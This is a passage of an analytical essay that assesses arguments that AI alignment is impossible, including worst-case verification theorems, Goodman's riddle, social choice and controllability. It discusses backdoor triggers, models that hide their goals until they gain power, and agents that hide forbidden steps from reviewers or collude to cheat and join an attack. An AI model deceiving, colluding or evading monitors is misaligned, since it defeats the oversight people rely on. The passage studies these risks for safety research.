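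A common type of unit in neural networks outputs $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is its weighted input plus a constant. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, such units can do logic:

$$\text{NOT } x = 1-x \qquad x \text{ AND } y = \max(0,\,x+y-1) \qquad x \text{ OR } y = 1-\max(0,\,1-x-y)$$

A network can therefore compute any formula built from these three operations. For any such formula with $m$ variables, we can build a network that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. This network is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning it is true for every setting of its variables. So a fast way to check that a network is safe on every input would also be a fast test for tautologies.

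Nobody has a fast test for tautologies, and none can exist unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists believe is false. Trying every setting of the variables works, but 60 variables have about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ settings, which would take about 37 years to check at a billion a second, and each further variable doubles the time. Yao's hardness proof relies on the difficulty of testing for tautologies. Agarwal relies on a related 2017 theorem that finding a bad input is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

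These theorems are about the worst case. For any fast method there are networks that defeat it, but the network someone wants to check may not be one of them. Finding mathematical proofs is hard in the same sense, since deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is also NP-complete, yet an AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As with Dr. Ingenia's learning problem, a theorem about arbitrary cases doesn't tell us how hard a particular case is. Designers may also be able to make networks that are easier to analyse.

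Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI with bad goals will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs to a given system, but the hardness theorems are about the system that is hardest to check. Exploiting rare situations doesn't make an AI hard to analyse, unless it or somebody else can shape its weights to resist analysis.

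Somebody could deliberately hide dangerous behavior in a network. Yao describes a network with a hidden cryptographic key that causes a catastrophe on certain inputs, and argues that no one could detect this without breaking the cryptography. But about half of all inputs cause the catastrophe in Yao's version, so ten random tests would have about a 99.9% chance of exposing it. A trigger that almost never occurred would be much harder for a checker to find.

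### What if the checker can read the weights?

Agarwal says that a checker can't always have all three of the properties one would want, but that any two are possible together.

| Kind of checker | Never approves an unsafe network | Never rejects a safe one | Always fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solver, such as Reluplex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Method that computes cautious bounds on the outputs, such as α-β-CROWN | Yes | No | Yes |
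| Checker that approves everything | No | Yes | Yes |

The third kind is worthless, and the first two work only for precisely stated properties and limited ranges of input. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness shows that no checker can have all three properties for every network. Agarwal offers a second proof that is meant to hold however much computing power the checker has.

It uses a system with one parameter, θ, which outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 and another with θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those numbers. A checker that tries only inputs outside that range can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one. Agarwal argues that something similar holds for any finite set of tests.

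But Agarwal's definitions give the checker the system itself, including θ, so it can compare θ with 0.05 in one step and always be correct. The proof works only if the checker can only submit inputs and see the answers. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's AI is in that position, and no finite number of prompts will tell the auditor how the AI responds to all the others. This limit is important in practice, but it comes from the auditor's restricted access to the system.

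### An infinitely thin target

Yao begins with a paradox. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for complex behaviour, yet Yao says that teaching a machine to be safe would require examples covering every rule, and that we would need the list to produce them. But learning doesn't require a complete set of examples. If it did, no machine could learn English grammar and no child could learn manners. Yao is right if the claim is only that incomplete examples don't guarantee perfect behaviour, but that applies to children too.

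Yao claims in one of his pillars that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, so weights picked at random would have zero probability of being safe. In the proof, he measures each network's safety margin and claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push it below the required level. But he also says that the margin changes continuously with the weights. If the required margin is 1 and a network has 1.5, every sufficiently small change leaves it above 1, so the safe settings around it fill a region of positive size.

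Yao's own experiment also contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met Yao's safety threshold, but there should have been none if the safe set had measure zero. In a companion result, Yao concludes that training will almost never reach the safe settings, but assumes as an axiom that they form an extremely thin set.

Yao also argues that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, and that checking for such a rate is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. But the theorem covers only error rates below $2^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of bits in the input, because an imperfect network must fail on at least one of its $2^m$ inputs. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29. A network with 29-bit inputs has about 537 million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer can try all of them. For larger inputs,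 the threshold drops below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't apply to the error rate Yao proposes.

Random testing can then help. To be 99 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a billion, one needs $n$ tests without a failure, where

$$(1-10^{-9})^n \leq 0.01$$

which gives about 4.6 billion tests. Yao imagines an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second, and one copy of it would finish in 53 days. The tests must resemble the situations in which people will use the AI, and someone has to recognise a failure when it happens. They also say little about an opponent who deliberately looks for the rare failures, or about an AI that can tell when it is being tested. These are serious difficulties, but Yao's hardness theorem isn't about them.

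### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. The main theorem assumes, among other things, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next modification will change its safety status. This is Rice's theorem again, applied to the property "keeps its safety status". Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a system's lasting safety until its behavior has stopped changing, and that a system with fixed behavior is narrow rather than general.

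The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but the conclusion is about each individual program. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every question with a number and never answers 13, and suppose each modification adds 1 to all its answers. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. For example, it can make a safe program unsafe, by turning one that always answers 12 into one that always answers 13. No algorithm can tell for every safe program whether the next modification will make it unsafe, because that would require knowing whether the program ever answers 12. But if a program always answers 20, its later versions answer 21, 22, 23 and so on. It never stops changing, and anyone can prove that it will never answer 13.

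Gumbau Mezquita could fairly reply that a program that counts upwards isn't a general intelligence. But intelligence isn't part of the theorem, so the paper would need a further argument that no intelligent system could have a proof of this kind. An unchanging system also probably doesn't have to be narrow. A universal Turing machine never changes its table of instructions, yet it can compute whatever any computer can. An AI could likewise keep its code fixed and learn by writing to its memory.

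According to the paper, the theorem doesn't apply if designers allow only a fixed set of harmless modifications, though the system would then lose some of its ability to improve itself. Designers could also require a proof of safety before each change. Either way they would have to give up some improvements, which a company in a hurry might choose not to do even though it is mathematically possible.

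Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because any supervisor that can judge a general AI must be a general AI itself and so needs its own supervisor, without end. This worry is reasonable if the supervisor has to predict what the other AI will do, but it doesn't hold if the supervisor only checks proofs. The program that checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far simpler than the AI that helped to find it.

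### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues start with operations that always finish, such as additions and multiplications. A network with a fixed number of layers combines a fixed number of them, so it always finishes too. They then add a judge, a program that checks whether the network's output is acceptable for a given input. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge accepts, so every output of the system passes the judge, whatever the network's weights. NP-hardness is no obstacle, because nobody has to analyse the network.

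This guarantee is real, and it is useful where the standard is simple. If a network should output a probability, for example, a last step can force every number into the range from 0 to 1. For an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company's accounts, somebody would have to write a judge that recognises bad advice or fraud. Melo and colleagues call that problem outer alignment and set it aside. A judge that checks one output at a time could also approve twenty harmless-looking steps that together empty a bank account.

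An agent that keeps calling an LLM until the LLM outputs a stop signal may run forever, and Rice's theorem applies again if the agent's memory is unlimited. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps, whatever the LLM outputs.

Their other suggestion is to give the AI a goal in which the cost of continuing eventually outweighs any reward:

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

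Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds every possible reward. The AI is guaranteed to stop only if it actually pursues $U$. Melo and colleagues set out to answer whether an AI pursues the goal its designers gave it, so this suggestion assumes an answer to their question, while the counter doesn't. They also warn that a system that always stops isn't necessarily aligned.

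### Which guarantees are out of reach

The theorems rule out some guarantees for good, but not the one most people would want, a guarantee for a particular AI.

| Guarantee | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One checker that always answers and is right about every program | Impossible |
| One checker that is fast and right about every neural network | Impossible if P ≠ NP |
| Certainty about untested inputs from a limited number of tests, with no other knowledge of the system | Impossible |
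| Proof that a system designed for the purpose meets a precisely stated standard | Possible, and engineers have done it for some software |
| Proof that a particular large model will never deceive its users | Nobody has one, and none of these theorems rules it out |

Better AI can't overturn the three impossibilities, but it doesn't need to, because nobody has to check every program before running one. It may make proofs about particular systems much easier to produce, now that AI can write millions of lines of mathematics for a computer to check. But proving that a model never deceives its users first requires defining deception precisely enough for a computer to test, and all of these theorems assume such a definition.

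## How far does the record of past arguments bear on alignment?

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. Some arguments that alignment is impossible start instead from the limits of evidence, conflicts between people's values, or the idea of control itself. Many of their claims about machines would also be true of people.

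### Honest until midnight

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) compares two rules that an LLM might learn. The first is to tell people the truth. The second is to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie whenever that serves its goals. Everything the model did before that date would fit both rules, so no test before then could show which one it had learned. The date has passed without a takeover, but anyone can restate the argument with a later date.

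The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the original version of this puzzle in 1955. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) explains, the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colors for emeralds dug up after that time. Nobody expects those emeralds to be blue, but it is hard to say what justifies expecting green.

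"Grue" seems artificial to us because its definition mentions a time, but "green" would seem artificial for the same reason to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which has the same definition with the colours swapped. She would have to define "green" as grue if observed before the deadline and bleen otherwise. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in the way we classify things, perhaps by historical accident. Aaronson is less troubled, and remarks that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect to make wrong predictions.

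Arvan holds that looking inside a model doesn't help, because researchers can observe it in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet. In particular, no test has given an AI real power over humanity. He concludes that safe, aligned LLMs "can never be achieved", and that we can only manage AI as we manage people, with police, armies and social pressure.

The argument doesn't depend on how LLMs work, so it passes the design test, but it does badly on the existence test. A calculator that has always added correctly may follow the rule "add correctly until next March", and a friend who has been honest for twenty years may be honest only until midnight. Arvan accepts something like this about people, which is why he turns to policing. But our evidence that policing deters crime also comes from the past and fits "policing deters crime until midnight" just as well, so if the argument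 defeats safety testing, it defeats his alternative too.

Arvan's conclusion also fails the scope test, because a model may have learned the honest rule even if no finite set of observations proves that it has. He holds that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, since infinitely many misaligned rules fit the same data. But emeralds aren't likely to turn blue just because there are infinitely many dates on which they might.

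Developers also have access to a network's weights, not just its behaviour. Fixed weights determine the probabilities for the next token after every possible prompt, so they can't fit both of Arvan's rules. Finding out which rule they fit is hard, because there are far too many prompts to try and nobody can yet read such rules off the weights. This is a serious problem, but better tools could reduce it, whereas no tool would help with Goodman's riddle.

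Arvan has a better argument mixed in with this one. Emeralds have nothing to gain by staying green until a deadline, but a model with bad goals would do best to hide them until it had the power to act on them. LLMs can sometimes tell when somebody is testing them. "Honest until I have power" is then no more arbitrary than the behaviour of an embezzler who waits until he has access to the accounts. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is a patient deceiver of this kind and a 90 per cent chance that it is honest. Both would pass every test, so

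$$\text{odds after testing}=\underbrace{\frac{0.1}{0.9}}_{\text{odds before}}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{deceiver})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}=\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{1}=\frac{1}{9}$$

and after a million tests the chance that it is a deceiver is still 10 per cent. A careless liar, by contrast, who lied in one answer out of a hundred, would almost certainly slip up within a thousand questions.

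How likely training is to produce a patient deceiver is an empirical question, so it can't be settled by counting the rules that fit the data. Arvan's examples don't help much either. He mentions that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened to kill a philosophy professor within months of its release. This was misbehaviour, but a system that was hiding its goals would be very unlikely to begin by making threats.

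### Whose values?

People disagree about what an AI should do, and a group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's are not. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Carol ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

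Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks that AI may escape Arrow's theorem, partly because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare how strongly different people feel. He worries more about theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles. With invented numbers for how well people's lives go, they are roughly:

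1. A thousand people at level 100 are at least as good as any population, however large, at level 3 or below.
2. Raising those thousand to 101 and adding a million people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living, doesn't make things worse.
3. Putting everyone at level 2 instead, so that all are equal, doesn't make things worse either.
4. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 makes things better.

The last three principles imply that the population of a million or so people at level 3 is better than the original thousand, but the first implies that it isn't. So anyone who ranks all populations must give up at least one of the four principles.

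Eckersley infers that an AI that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every possible outcome. Training it on human choices wouldn't remove the problem, because the people making those choices hold the conflicting principles. He suggests that the AI should be uncertain about the ranking. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so if the AI assigns probabilities to different rankings, the four probabilities of a violation add up to at least 1 and can't all be below a quarter. With $n$ principles in the circle, they can't all be below $1/n$. When the rankings conflict, the AI could ask a person or do nothing, though Eckersley admits that none of the options is ideal.

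This theorem would rule out perfectly aligned people and institutions as well as machines. Eckersley makes this point about bureaucracies that follow rigid rules, such as Britain's National Health Service, which counts the years of life a treatment saves and weights them by quality. He adds that even small decisions about doctors' time can involve the same conflicts. He is right, but hospitals still leave patients better off despite these conflicts. If no one can satisfy all four principles, alignment should not be defined as satisfying all of them.

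He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved this, and I doubt it, because an agent could be very uncertain about population ethics and still be quite sure that it didn't want to be switched off.

Other results concern the usual way of training LLMs on people's preferences. Developers fit a reward model, which scores answers to predict which ones human judges will prefer, and then train the LLM to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when judges disagree, fitting the scores amounts to holding an election. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers by the Borda rule, which orders them by how often a random judge prefers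 each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

A known weakness of the Borda rule is that adding a slightly worse version of a losing answer can make that answer win. If 60 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B, A comes first. LLMs produce rewordings all the time, so the choices might also include a rewording of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. But B wins 40 per cent of the time against A and always against its own rewording, an average of 70 per cent, so B comes first although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

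Researchers have a repair for this, which is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. It works for any fixed measure of closeness, though somebody has to choose the measure. Halpern and colleagues describe several other limits of the same sort:

| Limit | What eases it |
|---|---|
| A reward model with too few adjustable parameters can give the lower score to an answer that every judge prefers | With a separate score for every answer, the problem disappears, but the model can't generalise |
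| One comparison per judge can't distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is bitterly split | Two comparisons per judge are enough, under mild conditions |
| Scores can't represent a circle like Ann, Ben and Carol's | Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores, and trains the model to vary its answers so that no rival policy beats it on average |

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) continues the work on such guarantees and studies answers whose distances from one another can be measured.

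On the design test, these results resemble the theorem about single-layer perceptrons. They are correct, but they apply to particular ways of collecting and combining preferences, and may stop mattering when developers adopt others. Ann, Ben and Carol will still disagree under any method, as members of a parliament do.

### The order to disobey

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't remain safely in control of a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concedes that simpler systems are controllable, and calls a noughts-and-crosses program "in every sense fully controllable". But he thinks we will eventually have to face the hardest case as AI progresses.

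Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do her good. Yampolskiy argues that people can be "either protected or respected, but not both", because they give up some control with each step towards safety.

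He tries to prove that explicit control is impossible by imagining an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" Obeying that order means disobeying, so the AI fails to follow an order whatever it does. The argument is correct, but it proves only that nobody can follow every order. An army recruit couldn't follow that order either, which wouldn't show that armies are beyond control, and a sensible recruit or machine would ask what the order meant.

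His more interesting argument, about delegated control, is that a superintelligent adviser must have values different from ours, since otherwise it would be of little use to us. But advisers are usually valuable for what they know. A doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still tell her something new. People also hand over control temporarily, as they do to an anaesthetist. It is fair to ask whether anyone could take control back from a superintelligence, but that is a question about power, which the four kinds of control don't settle.

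Yampolskiy adds impossibility theorems from several other fields. For example, he cites a theorem in control theory implying that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must contain a model of it, and argues that people can't model a superintelligence. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the furniture, because it only has to regulate temperature. How much people would have to model of a superintelligence likewise depends on what they need to prevent.

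He has since compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. Permanent control would require writing the most complex software in history without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more, while the system modified itself and malicious people interfered with it. Nobody has done this with any complex software, and formal verification never reaches complete certainty. Unlike a failure of computer security, a failure of control might leave nobody alive to try again.

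The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds, because conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines but no such law forbids correct software. The software in aircraft and power stations would also fail the standard of no bugs for a century, yet people use it because it is good enough and they can correct it after an accident. Yampolskiy replies that there is no such thing as partial safety when everyone's survival is at stake. But he also writes that a system with somewhat limited abilities could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk".

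Lasting safety doesn't require the risk to be zero. If the chance of an irreversible disaster were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. But if the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved each year, the total would never exceed

$$1\%+0.5\%+0.25\%+\dots=2\%$$

however long people went on. So everything depends on whether the risk falls as AI becomes more capable, and Yampolskiy expects the opposite.

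Koçak and colleagues compare his argument with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who appeared on the same podcast. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and compares these assistants to spam filters. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. An impossibility proof can't settle their main disagreements, which according to Koçak and colleagues are about how fast AI will improve and whether its failures will be recoverable.

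### Where the comparison breaks down

These arguments share two faults with earlier ones about machine intelligence. The first is concluding that no case works because no method works in every case. Yampolskiy does this when he argues from one order that nobody could follow to the impossibility of control, much as Jaeger and colleagues argued from the lack of a universal theory of relevance to a limit on every algorithm. The second is relying on a key term that has no agreed definition. Yampolskiy collects dozens of definitions of the control problem, from making AI that "won't want to do bad things" to formal conditions on preferences, and a system could satisfy some of them and fail others. The theorem about Dr. Ingenia had the same problem with the term "human-like".

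But the claim that alignment is impossible would be harder to show false than the older claims were. Yampolskiy quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned against declaring safe AI impossible because "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". The old claims were refuted in this way, as when one match disproved the claim that no computer would beat the world chess champion. But the claim that a particular AI will never seriously harm anyone is also universal, because it covers everything the system will ever do, and no number of successes can prove it. Someone could therefore build an aligned AI, and so refute the claim that alignment is impossible, without anyone being able to tell from the AI's behaviour that they had done so.

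Yudkowsky also pointed out that humans are minds and that some are nice. This is the existence test again, and it counters the claim that no physical system could have good values. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence. We trust people partly because no one is strong enough to overpower everyone else, and those who have come close have a poor record. In an online debate about whether alignment is possible, one participant proposed simulating the wisest and kindest people at 10,000 times normal speed. Another replied that a good person with that much power would face temptations no good person has faced before.

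Mistakes about alignment could also do much more harm than mistakes in the old debates about chess and translation. When Dreyfus was wrong about chess, he lost a game and some of his reputation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that anyone who activates a misaligned superintelligence will never be able to regain control of it or change its goals. This is a forecast, and LeCun, for one, rejects it. But if it has even a modest chance of being right, overestimating the difficulty of alignment does less harm than underestimating it.

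Finally, refuting an impossibility argument doesn't make the goal easy. The computer chess champion that Simon predicted arrived thirty years late, and nobody lost much by waiting. If safe superintelligence also turned out to be possible but took thirty years longer to achieve than superintelligence itself, knowing it was possible would be little comfort.

### Progress and misbehaviour in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and claims that a source doesn't support. An agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores, and repeated the process for up to two days. For all ten, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model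 on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Experienced researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

This is good evidence against the claim that developers can't reliably reduce misbehaviour at all. It doesn't address the problem of the patient deceiver, because existing tests can measure all ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that their result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. They also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents, for example, hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. That figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught.

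Developers had a much worse experience in July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents helped one another cheat on a test of hacking skills, and that 700 of them joined an attack on another company. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so they weren't the patient deceivers that Arvan describes. But OpenAI had not intended any of this, and the systems were far short of superintelligence. The incident suggests that alignment was not under control in practice. It doesn't confirm any of the impossibility arguments, all of which would apply just as well if the agents had behaved perfectly.

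Encouraging results, like discouraging ones, can stop holding when methods change. The investigators could work out why agents joined the attack because these models write out their reasoning in words. They would lose that advantage with a future model that reasoned without words or learned to write misleading ones. Similarly, a training method that makes a small model more honest may only teach a more capable one to avoid dishonesty when it is likely to be caught.

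Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pointed out that our ignorance of how models work creates two problems. Developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour, and nobody can easily find conclusive evidence of danger, which makes it hard to rally support for addressing it.

### Should anyone pay for a proof?

Some people hope that mathematics could supply that evidence. One participant in an online debate proposed a large prize, perhaps $10 million, for a proof that nobody can guarantee the alignment of ever more intelligent AI. The participant wanted a senator to be able to ask a chief executive why the company was building something that no one could ever guarantee was under human control. Yampolskiy quotes a similar thought from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees no strong evidence that alignment is impossible. Christiano says a proof would still make it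 easier for people to agree not to build an unaligned AI, because nobody wants to build one.

Critics in the debate doubted that a proof would have this effect. One objected that people need one aligned AI, not a test that works for every AI, and that a proof wouldn't stop a company content with being 99.9 per cent sure. If the world agreed that nobody should launch a superintelligence without a mathematical guarantee, most of the political battle would already be over, whether or not the guarantee had been proved impossible. Another critic expected the chief executive to tell the senator that the proof's assumptions didn't apply to the company's system. After the proofs about undecidability, that answer is easy to imagine, and it would sometimes be correct.

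Others wanted the prize to reward a proof in either direction, as a prize for settling the Riemann hypothesis would. The proposer agreed but worried that a proof that alignment is possible might make people feel safe too soon. Such a proof might well have that effect, because it could show that an aligned AI exists among all possible programs without giving anyone a way to find it.

The proposer later narrowed the question to whether a procedure with full knowledge of an AI can extract everything that will determine its choices in every possible situation. Rice's theorem already rules this out for arbitrary programs, and companies have continued their work anyway. I think a prize for another theorem of this kind would be wasted. Narrower negative results, such as the one about reworded answers, seem more useful because developers can learn from them what to change.

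AI can now do much of the work of finding a proof, so a search might not take much effort. But somebody would first have to define "aligned" mathematically. One participant thought a definition that most people accepted would be very valuable even if nobody ever proved anything with it.
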